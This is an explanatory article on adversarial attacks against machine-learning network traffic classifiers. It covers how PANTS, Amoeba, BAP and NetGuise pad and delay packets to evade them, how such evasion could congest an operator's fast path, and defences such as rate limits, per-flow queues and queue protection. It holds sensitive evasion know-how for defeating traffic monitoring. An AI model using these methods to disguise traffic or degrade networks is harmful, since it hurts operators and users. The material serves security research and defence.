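The longest gap must be 65 milliseconds, so at least one gap must equal 65 and none may exceed it. The first gap would need another 55 milliseconds, which is far too much, and the attacker does not control the server's gap. That leaves the third gap, which reaches 65 with 15 milliseconds of delay. The client could still add up to 5 milliseconds to its first gap, but suppose the solver adds none.

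| Feature | Original flow | PGD's value | Flow the attacker can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet length | 500 bytes | 800 bytes | 800 bytes |
| Mean gap | 33.3 ms | 42 ms | 38.3 ms |
| Longest gap | 50 ms | 65 ms | 65 ms |

PANTS runs the classifier on the last column. The flow succeeds if its mean gap of 38.3 milliseconds is enough to make the classifier mislabel it. It fails if, for example, the label changes only above 40 milliseconds. PANTS also checks the earlier flow, which has padding but no delay.

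If the solver finds no flow, that does not prove the original flow is safe, because the solver looks only for flows with exactly the values that PGD produced. In this example, a flow with a mean length of 810 bytes might have misled the model. The example also leaves out the cap on how many packets the attacker may pad. The main experiments set the cap at 20% of a flow's packets, so the attacker could not pad any in a three-packet flow.

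### Longer flows

Real flows can have hundreds of packets, and the solver's search grows quickly with each one. Dummy packets make it worse, since every possible placement requires a separate run. For a flow of *n* packets and up to *j* dummy packets, the number of runs is

Σ C(*m* + *n*, *m*), summed over *m* = 0, 1, …, *j*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For four packets and up to two dummies that gives 1 + 5 + 15 = 21 runs. For longer flows and the 20 dummy packets that the experiments permit, it is hopeless.

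If the solver runs out of time, PANTS cuts the flow into chunks and solves each one separately, placing dummy packets only at the end of a chunk. It has to approximate some features. For example, every chunk must match PGD's value for the mean gap, while the total duration is divided equally among the chunks. Features such as the number of different packet lengths are hard to split up, so PANTS ignores them at this stage. The final check catches flows that these shortcuts spoil. According to Jin and Apostolaki, going from 10 chunks to 20 changed the success rate by only 3%, and PANTS generated about 1.7 flows per second. The rate was only about 0.3 per second for in-path attackers against the multilayer perceptron and the random forest, where the attacker has few options and the features are complicated.

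### How often PANTS succeeds

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on three tasks with public data. The first was to detect VPN traffic among 8,577 flows. The second was to identify which of 18 mobile applications had produced each of 7,134 flows. The third was to infer video-call resolution from each of 37,274 one-second samples of Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Cisco Webex traffic. For each task they trained a multilayer perceptron, a random forest, a transformer and a convolutional network, whose accuracies on unaltered traffic were between 77% and 94%.

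The end-host attacker could delay, pad and add packets within the limits given earlier, while the in-path attacker could only delay them. Combining the three tasks, four models and two attackers gave 24 cases.

The two rival methods were Amoeba and BAP. Amoeba is a black-box attack that learns by trial and reward. BAP is a white-box attack that trains a generator to perturb each packet, and it requires a model with gradients all the way from packets to label. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest success rates over repeated runs for an end-host attacker against the transformer that identified applications.

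| Method | Median success rate | Range in one case |
|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 35.31% | 99.75–100% |
| Amoeba | 19.57% | 76.15–93.45% |
| BAP | 10.31% | 43.89–54.25% |

In the published version, Jin and Apostolaki report that PANTS is 70% more likely than Amoeba to find a misleading flow, and "2x more likely" than BAP. Dividing the medians instead gives 1.8 times Amoeba's rate and 3.4 times BAP's. The reported figures are probably medians of case-by-case comparisons. BAP can't attack the multilayer perceptron or the random forest, because the feature computation in front of them blocks the gradient, so its median covers only half of the cases.

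I would expect a white-box attack to beat a black-box one, but Amoeba did better than BAP without any knowledge of the model's internals.

Jin and Apostolaki attribute BAP's low success rate to the fact that it perturbs each packet separately and so can't enforce limits on the whole flow, such as the 20% cap on delay. Flows that break the limits don't count as successes. Amoeba was also at a disadvantage because it was built to get past censors, and Jin and Apostolaki had to adapt it to these attackers and to models with more than two classes. PANTS was 51% more likely to succeed than Amoeba for end-host attackers and about twice as likely for in-path attackers.

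Success rates also varied widely around the median. End-host attackers misled the application classifiers in 81.12% of attempts against the multilayer perceptron, 94.25% against the convolutional network and 99.80% against the transformer. Because the overall median was 35.31%, attackers must have succeeded far less often in at least half of the 24 cases. An operator would learn little from the median and should test its own model against the attackers it expects.

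The formal definition of success accepts any wrong label, and with 18 applications there are 17 of those, so even a 99.80% success rate does not mean that a developer could get nearly any flow labelled as an online game. PANTS also starts from a complete recording, so it can choose an early delay to suit packets that come much later. A sender on a live connection can't do this because it has to release each packet before the rest of the flow exists.

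## How are they computed without the model, and on live traffic?

PANTS assumes access to the classifier and a recording of the complete flow. A developer who wants their traffic on an operator's fast path usually has neither. Some methods work without the model but need the complete flow, while BAP in its basic form needs the model but not the complete flow.

Attackers without the model can query the target, develop the attack on a surrogate model, or use reinforcement learning to choose how to send each packet. In *Black-box Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Network Traffic Classification* (2019), Usama, Qayyum and colleagues used an early black-box attack to evade deep-learning classifiers. They saw such attacks as a threat to plans for networks that run themselves.

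### Querying the target

An attacker who receives scores can estimate the gradient with ZOO. In its simplest form, the method raises one input slightly, lowers it by the same amount and compares the two losses:

∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (*L*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)) / 2*h*.

Here *h* is a small step and *e*ᵢ is a vector that is 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. If a classifier uses the sizes and gaps of 30 packets, it has 60 inputs, so one full gradient takes 120 queries and ten steps of PGD take 1,200. That many queries is easy to run in a laboratory. Against an operator, the attacker has to send a flow for each query, and the network doesn't return scores.

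Even the label can be hard to get. In *Amoeba*, Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023) consider an attacker who is a user behind a national firewall. The censor doesn't announce its decisions, so they suggest opening a series of connections, each slightly longer than the last. When a new connection fails because the censor has blocked the address or port, the previous one must have been flagged. This works only if the censor reacts quickly. The attacker also loses an address or a port each time a connection is flagged, so Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has many machines on both sides of the firewall.

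### Practising on a surrogate

The attacker can run white-box methods on a surrogate model and send the resulting flows to the real target. This works only if the flows transfer, meaning that they also mislead the target. They often do, because models trained for the same task on similar traffic tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020), Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr tested whether dummy packets computed on one model also mislead another. Their task was website fingerprinting, in which an observer guesses from encrypted traffic which site somebody is visiting. The traffic came from Tor, an anonymity network of volunteer relays. They computed the packets on one convolutional network, the surrogate, and sent the altered flows to another, the target. Among flows that both models had originally classified correctly, they divided the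 number that misled the target by the number that misled the surrogate. This ratio was 31% with 100 dummy packets, 86% with 500 and 97% with 1,000.

The transfer figures cover only flows that the surrogate had already misclassified, so the attack's overall success rate is lower. In a separate test, 100 dummy packets misled the surrogate on about half of the flows, so a transfer figure of 31% would mean that the target misclassified only about 15% of all flows. Both models were also trained on the same dataset, which few outsiders could obtain.

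Wu and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender separate recordings from the same network. Their system, NetGuise, was trained against a transformer. That transformer gave the attacker's chosen label to 93 to 94% of flows, and a separately trained model of the same design did so for 80 to 82%. Transfer between different designs is less certain. Liu and colleagues found that flows transferred well between a decision tree and a random forest, and between two of their neural networks, but not always between models of different kinds.

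### Perturbations that ignore the packets to come

Later packets in a live flow are unknown, so Sadeghzadeh and colleagues inserted one fixed perturbation for each class. *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021) describes dummy packets that also work whatever the user sends.

BAP, the method that Nasr and colleagues developed, instead trains a generator *G*, a small neural network that turns random numbers *z* into a perturbation. Training looks for the generator that maximises

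𝔼_z [ Σₓ *L*(*f*(*M*(*x*, *G*(*z*))), *f*(*x*)) ],

which is the classifier's total loss over recorded flows *x*, averaged over many random values of *z*. The generator never receives *x*, so a perturbation can be ready before the first packet leaves. New random numbers give a new perturbation, which makes it harder for a defender to learn one pattern and filter it out.

The function *M* turns the generator's output into a change that a network allows. To insert *n* dummy packets, it finds the *n* positions where the output is largest in absolute value, puts a packet at each and moves the later packets back. The sign of the output at each position determines the dummy packet's direction. Choosing the largest values has no useful gradient, so Nasr and colleagues wrote a substitute gradient so that training can continue. For delays, *M* limits their average and spread, and an optional training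 term makes them resemble ordinary network jitter.

One of the attacked classifiers, Deep Fingerprinting, recognised 95 websites with 92% accuracy from the directions of a flow's first 5,000 packets. Inserting 500 packets, or 11% more traffic, made it misclassify 91.8% of flows. A targeted attack with 1,000 inserted packets could make every flow look like a visit to certain sites, but it succeeded with only 67% of flows for the hardest site to imitate. These figures come from the 2020 preprint, and the peer-reviewed version, *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations*, followed in 2021.

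Ignoring the traffic has a price, since BAP can't take advantage of anything the flow has done so far.

### Learning to send one packet at a time

Amoeba, which Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, does use past traffic. Its learning program, called the agent, sits between the application and the network. The censor's classifier has only two labels, allowed and blocked.

The agent's state consists of the connection's original packets so far and the packets the agent sent in their place. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, compresses this history into a fixed-length vector. The action is the size of the next packet and any extra delay before it. If the application has 1,000 bytes to send and the agent chooses a 600-byte packet, it handles the remaining 400 bytes next. If it then chooses a 500-byte packet, the last 100 bytes are padding.

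An original packet of *s*ᵢ bytes can thus go out as *k* pieces of sizes *s*′ᵢ₁ to *s*′ᵢₖ, provided that

*s*′ᵢ₁ + … + *s*′ᵢₖ ≥ *s*ᵢ,

and that the gap before the first piece is no shorter than the original gap. The agent doesn't have to learn the size rule, because the software around it keeps offering the remaining bytes until they have all gone out.

After each packet the agent receives a reward of roughly

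*r* = *c* − λ₁·*D* − λ₂·*W*,

where *c* is 1 if the classifier would allow the flow as it stands and 0 if it would block it, *D* is a penalty for padding and splitting, and *W* is the added delay. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the attacker cares about cost. Splitting carries an additional charge because Amoeba otherwise tended to chop packets into tiny pieces.

One network, the actor, chooses the actions, while another, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again in similar states. In symbols, the actor's parameters θ change by

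θ ← θ + α · 𝔼[*A* · ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*)],

where π_θ(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the current state and *A* is how far the result exceeded the prediction. The classifier's gradient doesn't appear anywhere, so the method works on random forests as well as on neural networks.

Liu and colleagues tested Amoeba against six classifiers that were at least 99% accurate on unaltered flows. The traffic came from Tor and from V2Ray, a tunnelling tool popular in countries with censorship. The attack success rate averaged 94% and ranged from 87.5% to 99.4%. Training took 300,000 steps, each of which queried the classifier. When the agent received only a tenth of the rewards, which cut the queries to 30,000, the average success rate was still 79%.

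The padding used to disguise the traffic made up between 39% and 65% of all bytes sent in eleven of the twelve cases. At 65%, a flow is 2.8 times its original size, well beyond the 30% extra that Wu and colleagues allow.

Amoeba was also too slow for live use on the experiment's hardware. Each decision took 0.37 milliseconds on an older graphics processor, and 67.5% of the gaps between packets in the same direction were shorter than that. Liu and colleagues suggest storing successful flows as templates and fitting the user's data into them, with dummy data wherever the user has nothing to send. In their test, padding rose to between 61% and 76% of the traffic. This version also loses Amoeba's main advantage over BAP, because a template doesn't respond to the user's packets.

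### NetGuise and the reachable reference

NetGuise, from Wu and colleagues, sends no queries to the target. Its goal is harder than Amoeba's because the traffic must receive one particular allowed label. NetGuise can only pad and delay the first 30 packets.

For each flow, the system begins by choosing a reference, a recorded flow from the allowed application that it will use as a model for the disguise. Padding and delay can't reach many of these recordings, so NetGuise takes a sample of them, gives each one the score

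*S* = 0.3·*C*ₛ + 0.3·*C*_τ + 0.4·*C*_d

and keeps the highest. *C*_d is the share of packets whose directions already match, which gets the most weight because the attacker can't change directions. *C*ₛ measures whether the sizes are within reach:

*C*ₛ = exp(−(bytes to remove + padding beyond the budget) / original bytes).

*C*_τ does the same for gaps.

The video call has packets of 180, 1,200, 160 and 172 bytes and a padding budget of 513 bytes. A reference with packets of 300, 1,300, 400 and 200 bytes requires 488 bytes of padding and no shrinking, so *C*ₛ is 1. Another reference might have the same packets as the call, and so the same total volume, but with the first two sizes swapped. The attacker can't produce this reference because they would have to remove 1,020 bytes from one packet and add 1,020 to the other, which is 507 over budget, so *C*ₛ falls to 0.41.

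In a test on four pairs of source and target applications, choosing references this way raised the targeted evasion rate to 82.4%, from 68.9% with random references. The rate was 76.2% with references that were equally close to the source flow but chosen without regard to what padding and delay can do.

An encoder then turns every packet in the source flow and the reference into a vector of 64 numbers that represents its size, direction, gap and position. The next step is called cross-attention:

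*Z* = *H*_src + Attention(*H*_src, *H*_ref).

*H*_src contains the source packets' vectors, and *H*_ref contains the reference packets' vectors. The system compares each source vector with all the reference vectors and computes a weighted average in which the most relevant reference packets count most. It adds this average to the source vector, which then contains information about both the original packet and how it should change to follow the reference. When Wu and colleagues replaced the reference with a simple code for the target application, targeted evasion against their transformer fell from 79.5% to 58.2%.

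A small network turns each row of *Z* into two raw numbers, *o*ₛ for padding and *o*_τ for delay. The last step, the projection, converts them into changes that the attacker can make:

Δ*s*ₜ = σ(*o*ₛ) · min(*M* − *s*ₜ, *B*ₛ) and Δτₜ = σ(*o*_τ) · *B*_τ.

Here *M* is the maximum packet size, *B*ₛ and *B*_τ are the padding and delay left in the budget, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose σ(*o*ₛ) is 0.2 for the call's first packet. The packet gets 0.2 × 513, or about 103 bytes of padding, which leaves 410 in the budget. The second packet has room for only 300 more bytes, so a σ(*o*ₛ) of 0.5 adds 150.

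All these steps are differentiable. During training, NetGuise passes each disguised flow to a surrogate with fixed parameters and adjusts its own parameters to raise the surrogate's score for the desired label. Once trained, it processes each 30-packet window in one pass through its neural network, without a solver or search. That pass took 1.13 milliseconds, compared with 57 milliseconds for a version of PANTS that Wu and colleagues adapted to use a surrogate.

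The results suggest that a flow can be mislabelled as another class without looking much like it. In the VANT data, which come from VPN tunnels, voice packets average 196 bytes and streaming packets average 685. A 30% budget can bring only three or four of the 30 voice packets up to streaming size, yet NetGuise got 85.1% of voice flows labelled as streaming. It got 78.5% labelled as chat, although chat has gaps about ten times as long and the delay budget allows only a 50% increase. The boundary between classes must often lie far from typical traffic of the target class.

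### With and without the later packets

Those rates come from a test in which NetGuise receives all 30 packets before it changes the first. Wu and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit, because a real sender would have to hold back all 30 packets before sending any. In their other test, NetGuise receives only the packets up to the current one, with a placeholder for each later packet. It can't revise a packet's padding and delay once it has chosen them.

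The table gives targeted evasion in both tests, with the costs of the packet-by-packet version.

| Data and method | Whole window | Packet by packet | Extra bytes | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANT, NetGuise | 82.0% | 33.2% | 3.02% | 49.91% |
| VANT, BAP | 18.5% | 15.48% | 19.80% | 26.71% |
| VANT, Amoeba | 61.7% | 13.89% | 13.81% | 49.70% |
| UTMobileNet, NetGuise | 81.8% | 5.6% | 13.53% | 44.35% |
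| UTMobileNet, BAP | 22.2% | 4.11% | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| UTMobileNet, Amoeba | 64.0% | 1.63% | 24.52% | 37.17% |

On UTMobileNet, which contains traffic from mobile apps, NetGuise's 5.6% is barely an attack. Random padding and delay achieved 3.2% in the whole-window test.

The two columns of success rates differ in when the classifiers decide, as well as in foresight. The whole-window figures are averages over four classifiers that decide after 30 packets. The packet-by-packet figures are averages over decisions after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets, and an attack has little time to disguise traffic from a classifier that decides after five. But this explains only a small part of the gap. On VANT, NetGuise did not exceed 38% at any of the five points, and on UTMobileNet it reached 7.1% after 30 packets, slightly behind BAP.

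BAP ignores later packets in both tests, so its score should be about the same in each. On VANT it scored 18.5% with the whole window and 18.6% packet by packet after 30 packets, but on UTMobileNet it fell from 22.2% to 7.3%. Something besides the loss of later packets must have made the packet-by-packet test harder on UTMobileNet, perhaps the choice of classifier. The VANT comparison is therefore the better estimate of how much seeing later packets helps, and the drop from 81.8% to 5.6% probably exaggerates the benefit.

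Live attackers succeed much more often when they will accept any wrong label than when they need a specific one. Working packet by packet, NetGuise moved 56.3% of VANT flows and 41.9% of UTMobileNet flows out of their original class, compared with about 90% on both datasets when it had access to the whole window. The packet-by-packet rates would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt how an operator sorts traffic.

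On VANT, NetGuise also added very little padding, whereas with the whole window it had added around 27% more bytes. It added almost as much delay as the 50% limit allowed. BAP added about half as much delay, so it may suit a voice call better despite its lower success rate.

Wu and colleagues report that the packet-by-packet version of NetGuise needs 1.16 milliseconds per flow on VANT, compared with 37 milliseconds for BAP. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.13 milliseconds for a single pass over the whole window, because acting packet by packet should take one pass per packet. If 1.16 milliseconds is the time per packet, NetGuise would have the same problem as Amoeba with short gaps between packets. BAP's longer time is less of a drawback than it seems, because an attacker can generate its perturbations before the connection starts.

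### How general the gap is

The VANT result is good evidence that offline success rates overstate what a live attacker can achieve, at least for targeted evasion within a short window and a tight budget. Other experiments show that the size of the gap depends on those conditions. Nasr and colleagues misled Deep Fingerprinting on 91.8% of flows without knowing any later packets. In their comparison, Mockingbird, an earlier method that needs the flow in advance, lowered the same classifier's accuracy by 59.8 percentage points and added about five times as much traffic, so knowing later packets was clearly not decisive there.

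But BAP originally had 5,000 packets, could insert hundreds more, and could change the gaps between packets by amounts that averaged zero, so some gaps became shorter. Wu and colleagues limited it to 30 packets, with no insertions and only longer gaps, which probably explains much of its poor performance in their tests.

Amoeba's agent chose each packet from the history alone, so its 94% isn't an offline figure in the usual sense either. The agent faced two labels instead of five or more, could split packets and had no fixed limit on padding. When Wu and colleagues removed these advantages and made Amoeba act packet by packet, it reached 40% on VANT if the classifier decided after five packets, but under 3% if the classifier decided after ten. Early choices that satisfied the classifier apparently left the agent unable to evade it later in the flow.

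Sending a prepared flow over a network reduces the attack's success far less than being unable to see the later packets. Wu and colleagues replayed 200 flows through a virtual network with real packet processing, and 80.1% still received the desired label. Success fell by about 1.5 percentage points when the disguise relied on padding and 3 when it relied on delay, which small variations in timing can disturb.

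Unfamiliar traffic is a bigger problem. When NetGuise was trained only on video or only on VPN traffic and then used to disguise mobile traffic, its targeted success rate was 48.5% and 42.1% respectively, even with access to the whole window. A live attacker might well face unfamiliar traffic and an incomplete window at once, but Wu and colleagues tested them only separately.

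## How does a misclassified flow cause congestion?

A disguised flow uses capacity on whichever path the network assigns to its false label. Jin and Apostolaki describe an operator that has a fast but low-capacity path for real-time applications and relies on a learned classifier to keep all other traffic off it.

An application developer could alter the sizes and timing of some packets so that the classifier labels her backup tool as a game, which gives it an unfair advantage over competing products. She doesn't want congestion, and one application may be too small to cause any. But an attacker who controls a router could cause congestion deliberately by delaying packets in other people's bulk transfers until the classifier labels those transfers as real-time. The path for real-time traffic then fills with transfers that didn't need it, and the real games and calls are delayed or even stop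 working.

Jin and Apostolaki measured how often such disguises succeed, but no study seems to have measured the delay or loss they cause across an operator's network. The search for one was limited and could have missed it. The claim that evasion causes congestion therefore rests on reasoning about queues and on a few small emulations, none of which combines a computed disguise with a network that acts on the resulting label.

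### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The fast path can carry 1 Gb/s and already has 600 Mb/s of real-time traffic. Another 5 Gb/s of bulk traffic, such as downloads and backups, uses the slower route. If a share *m* of the bulk traffic, counted in bytes, gets the real-time label, the load on the fast path (demand divided by capacity) is

ρ = 0.6 + 5*m*.

In the simplest queue model, known as M/M/1, the average time a packet spends at the link, including its own transmission, is

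*T* = *S* / (1 − ρ),

where *S* is the service time, the average time needed to transmit one packet. A 1,500-byte packet takes 12 microseconds at 1 Gb/s.

| Bulk traffic mislabelled | Load | Mean delay in service times | Mean delay at 12 µs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 2.5 | 0.03 ms |
| 4% | 80% | 5 | 0.06 ms |
| 6% | 90% | 10 | 0.12 ms |
| 7.6% | 98% | 50 | 0.6 ms |
| 8% | 100% | no steady state | keeps growing |

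The increase from 6% to 7.6% adds only 80 Mb/s but multiplies the delay by five. Before the attack, the same 80 Mb/s would have raised the path's delay from 2.5 service times to 3.1.

The model assumes that packets arrive independently, their transmission times follow an exponential distribution, they wait in a single queue with unlimited room, and senders never change their rate. Real traffic arrives in bursts, which usually makes queues longer at the same load.

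The last column shows that on a link this fast, even 50 service times is too short for a caller to notice. Serious harm starts when demand exceeds capacity. With 9% of the bulk traffic mislabelled, demand is 1.05 Gb/s, which is 50 Mb/s more than the link can carry. A buffer with room for 100 milliseconds of traffic fills in two seconds. After that, the link drops nearly 5% of packets, and the rest wait about 100 milliseconds. Harm starts earlier on slower links. At 10 Mb/s, a full-size packet takes 1.2 milliseconds to send, so 50 service times is 60 milliseconds.

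### Senders that slow down

Most bulk transfers use TCP, which slows down when packets are lost, so the mislabelled downloads would not keep demand at 105% of capacity for long. But common versions of TCP then speed up again until they lose more packets. This keeps the buffer fairly full, so packets from a call that shares the buffer still have to wait.

The 8% threshold also becomes unreliable because a TCP transfer speeds up for as long as there is spare capacity. A few large downloads could take all of the remaining 400 Mb/s even if they made up far less than 8% of the bulk traffic on their old route.

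A newer standard called L4S is designed to keep the queue short. Routers mark packets as soon as a small queue forms, and compatible senders slow down slightly at each mark, before any packets are lost. These senders' traffic goes through a separate low-latency queue. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (2026) reports a test of such a queue, limited to 200 Mb/s on a 1 Gb/s link. When the low-latency senders tried to send anything from 100 to 300 Mb/s, their average queueing delay stayed at about 2.5 to 3 milliseconds. Ordinary traffic still got the remaining 800 Mb/s or so.

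That result depends on every sender in the low-latency queue slowing down. Correia, Shirmarz and colleagues (2026), in *When ECN Lies*, put one that doesn't into the queue. Three TCP connections shared a bottleneck of about 10 Mb/s for three minutes. One was an honest L4S sender, one was an ordinary sender, and the third was an ordinary sender that falsely marked its packets as L4S. The third ignored the routers' marks and slowed down only after losses. It held 11.1 Mb/s throughout, while the honest L4S flow fell by about 98% to 0.24 Mb/s and the ordinary one got 1.71 Mb/s. (These add up to more than 10 Mb/s because the emulated router limited packets per second, not bits.)

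The attacker here forged two header bits and didn't have to mislead a model. But a bulk flow that a classifier wrongly put into such a queue would probably do similar damage, because its sender would still react to congestion in the same way.

### Directed and random errors

Every classifier makes mistakes, and an operator can plan for them. In the example, the 600 Mb/s on the fast path might already include some bulk traffic that the classifier mislabels on an ordinary day. The errors an attacker causes are added to these, and they all put more bulk traffic on the fast path.

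If an attacker chooses which 400 Mb/s of traffic gets a wrong label, all of it can be bulk traffic that moves to the fast path and fills it. When the same amount is mislabeled at random across all 5.6 Gb/s, about 357 Mb/s of bulk traffic moves onto the fast path and 43 Mb/s of real-time traffic moves off it. If there are five traffic classes and only one uses the fast path, most random errors put traffic in the other classes.

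| Source of the 400 Mb/s of errors | Load on the fast path | Mean delay in service times |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, bulk to real-time only | 100% | no steady state |
| Random, two classes | 91% | 12 |
| Random, five classes | 65% | 2.8 |

The last row assumes that a random error is equally likely to produce any of the four wrong labels.

An attacker can also choose the largest flows, the busiest hour and the weakest link. An experiment in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026) shows how much flow size matters. Nair and Kurup, who work at the US cable operator Comcast, propose a priority class for traffic from AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks over a series of network requests. They tested it on a real Linux network stack with synthetic traffic and a 200 Mb/s link, of which the priority class could use up to 60 Mb/s.

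The priority class carried 180 correctly marked agent sessions and 20 bulk transfers falsely marked as priority. The bulk transfers were only a tenth of the sessions, but each carried about 30 times as much data as an agent session, so together they made up roughly three-quarters of the traffic in the class. Demand rose to about 150 Mb/s, and the agent sessions' mean delay rose from 0.11 to 19.9 milliseconds. Twenty extra sessions of ordinary size would have added about 4 Mb/s, leaving the class under its limit.

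This measurement is the closest to the fast-path scenario, but the false sessions got in by declaring a priority, with all checks switched off. An attacker who has to mislead a classifier needs targeted evasion, because a wrong label adds load to the fast path only if it is the label that path accepts. Wu and colleagues measured packet-by-packet success rates for NetGuise of 33.2% on VPN traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic. If these rates applied to bytes as well as flows, an attacker in the worked example would have to disguise about a quarter of all bulk traffic to fill the path at the higher rate. At the lower rate, disguising all of it would bring the load only to 88%, with a mean delay of about eight service times.

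A compromised router would probably be less effective than NetGuise, which controls both ends of a tunnel and can pad packets. In Jin and Apostolaki's tests, PANTS misled video-resolution classifiers about 37% of the time by only delaying packets, but any wrong resolution counted as a success. A router also has access only to the flows that pass through it. Filling a path with misclassified traffic looks hard unless the attacker sits where much of the bulk traffic passes, or the path has little spare capacity.

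### Urgent traffic in the slow class

The opposite error puts a call or a game in the class meant for downloads. Nearly all of the harm is to the mislabelled flows, and the fast path doesn't become congested. If the classifier mislabels a tenth of the real-time traffic in the example, the load on the fast path falls from 60% to 54%, so an operator who monitors only load would see an improvement.

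The delay for a flow misclassified into the slow class depends on how the operator runs that class. A longer route with spare capacity may add only a few milliseconds, but a low-priority queue on a busy link adds more. In one of Nair and Kurup's tests, which used only honest traffic, bulk transfers in the low-priority class waited about 100 milliseconds during a burst, compared with 4 or 5 milliseconds for web traffic. A call mislabeled as bulk would have joined that queue. According to the RFC Editor's *Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput (L4S) Internet Service*, demanding interactive applications start to feel unnatural when the total delay exceeds 50 milliseconds, or even 20.

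This error is also easier to cause because the attacker can use any label that leads to a slower class. NetGuise succeeded far more often when it didn't need one particular label. An attacker who controls a router could ruin a call directly by holding back its packets, but evasion might be harder to trace because the attacker would delay only the first few packets and the operator's own queues would delay the rest.

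Sometimes a network misclassifies flows without an attacker. Nair and Kurup checked whether flows marked as agent traffic were genuine by measuring how regular the gaps between packets were, and moved flows that failed to a slower class. A threshold they had chosen on a network without delay would have moved 68 to 75% of the genuine agent flows once the round trip took 150 milliseconds, even though only the delay had changed. They tested a single feature on synthetic traffic, but the result suggests that a classifier using timing can misclassify large numbers of genuine flows when network conditions change.

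### Padding and delay change the load

Disguised flows can be larger than the originals. If every mislabelled flow in the worked example carried 30% more bytes, the most that Wu and colleagues allow, mislabelling 6.2% of the bulk traffic would be enough to fill the fast path, instead of 8%. Delay raises the share needed. If a router makes each flow last 20% longer, the flow's average rate falls by a sixth and the share rises to 9.6%.

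Wu and colleagues tested the effect of padding on an emulated link with a capacity of 50 Mb/s and a queue of up to 256 packets in each direction. Each run replayed the first 30 packets of 20 flows at once, after NetGuise had disguised them. The first two columns of the table show the load in the busier direction before and after padding. The third shows the largest number of packets waiting in the two queues combined.

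| Original load | Load with padding | Peak queue | Packets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.9% | 11 | 0% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 27 | 0% |
| 75% | 92.9% | 83 | 0% |
| 100% | 123.7% | 217 | 1.84% |
| 125% | 154.3% | 356 | 4.26% |

Packet loss occurred only when the padded traffic exceeded the link's capacity. At an original load of 75%, the padding used most of the spare capacity, but the buffer prevented loss. In the last row, the link would have been overloaded even without padding.

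The loss figures are low for such heavy overload because the runs were short. If traffic kept arriving at 123.7% of capacity and the senders didn't slow down, the link would eventually have to drop about 19% of it, and at 154.3% about 35%. But each run had only 600 packets (20 flows of 30), and the buffers absorbed most of the excess before the traffic stopped. At the heaviest load, more than half of the packets were waiting in the queues at the peak.

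The test probably overstates how much NetGuise's padding would add to a real bulk transfer, because it includes only the 30 packets that NetGuise alters. In a download of 3,000 packets of similar size, adding 24% more bytes to the first 30 would increase the total by about a quarter of one percent. Methods that pad the whole flow add more traffic. Amoeba often more than doubled a flow's volume, and with volume doubled, 4% of the bulk traffic would be enough to fill the fast path. The experiment did not test the effect of mislabelling, because all its flows shared the same queues whatever their label.

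### Limits that don't depend on the label

Operators dealt with false priority marks long before learned classifiers, and several of their remedies still work when the label is wrong. The oldest is a rate limit for each class. IETF's *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Rec* (2024) describes the traditional arrangement, in which an operator gives certain traffic priority on part of the link's capacity and polices the rate of that traffic, so mislabelled traffic can take no more than that part.

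A separate fast path is limited by its own capacity, but on a shared link the operator has to limit the priority class, because otherwise it can crowd out all other traffic. Nair and Kurup simulated a burst of traffic with and without a flood of falsely marked packets at four times the class's normal limit. The flood raised the mean delay of ordinary users' traffic from 21.0 to 38.4 time steps when the class had no limit, and from 20.9 to 22.8 when it had one.

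The rate limit on the priority class does not protect the honest flows inside it. In the Linux test, the flood barely changed ordinary users' delay, which went from 0.054 to 0.059 milliseconds, but it raised the honest agents' delay to 19.9 milliseconds. The agents would have been better off without a priority class. In a conventional configuration, where they shared a class with web traffic, their delay under the same flood was 0.62 milliseconds. Raising the limit from 60 to 180 Mb/s cut their delay to 0.45 milliseconds, but only because the link had room for the whole flood. With the higher limit, a larger flood would have taken capacity from everyone else.

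Giving each flow its own queue protects honest members of a class better. If the link serves the queues in turn, a heavy flow mostly delays itself. When Nair and Kurup added per-flow queues inside the priority class, the honest agents' delay fell from 29 to 13 milliseconds in one version of the test. They also replaced the classes with fq_codel, a Linux scheduler that combines per-flow queues with early packet drops. At its tightest setting, honest agents waited 3.8 milliseconds during the flood and the false sessions about 120. Without a flood, however, agents waited 3.7 milliseconds under fq_codel, compared with 0.11 in the priority class.

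Admission control limits how many flows can join a class. If the operator in the worked example stopped assigning new flows to the fast path at 90% load, the average delay would stay at about ten service times no matter how many downloads had the false label. This only works if flows don't speed up after they are admitted, so TCP transfers would also need individual rate limits. Admission control also gives the attacker another way to do harm, because once disguised flows have filled the fast path to that limit, new flows from genuine games have to use the slow path.

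Nair and Kurup simulated a related measure for flows too new to check. Together, these flows are limited to a fifth of the priority class's rate, and any excess packets go out as ordinary traffic. Attackers who opened many short flows, each ending before the check, took between 7 and 14% of the priority service. When new flows got full priority immediately, the same attack took up to 69%.

*The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency* (Briscoe and White, 2026) describes the version of queue protection used in DOCSIS, the standard for internet access over cable television networks. The algorithm scores each flow by how much it contributes to queueing. When the delay is about to pass a threshold, it removes some or all packets of the highest-scoring flows from the low-latency queue. Briscoe and White expect it to do nothing unless misclassified traffic is present, and it treats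 accidental and malicious misclassification the same way.

This works for a large download disguised as a game, because the download can't fill the queue without raising its score. Many small disguised flows might be harder to handle, because together they could overload a queue even though no single flow stands out. Removing the worst few would help little.

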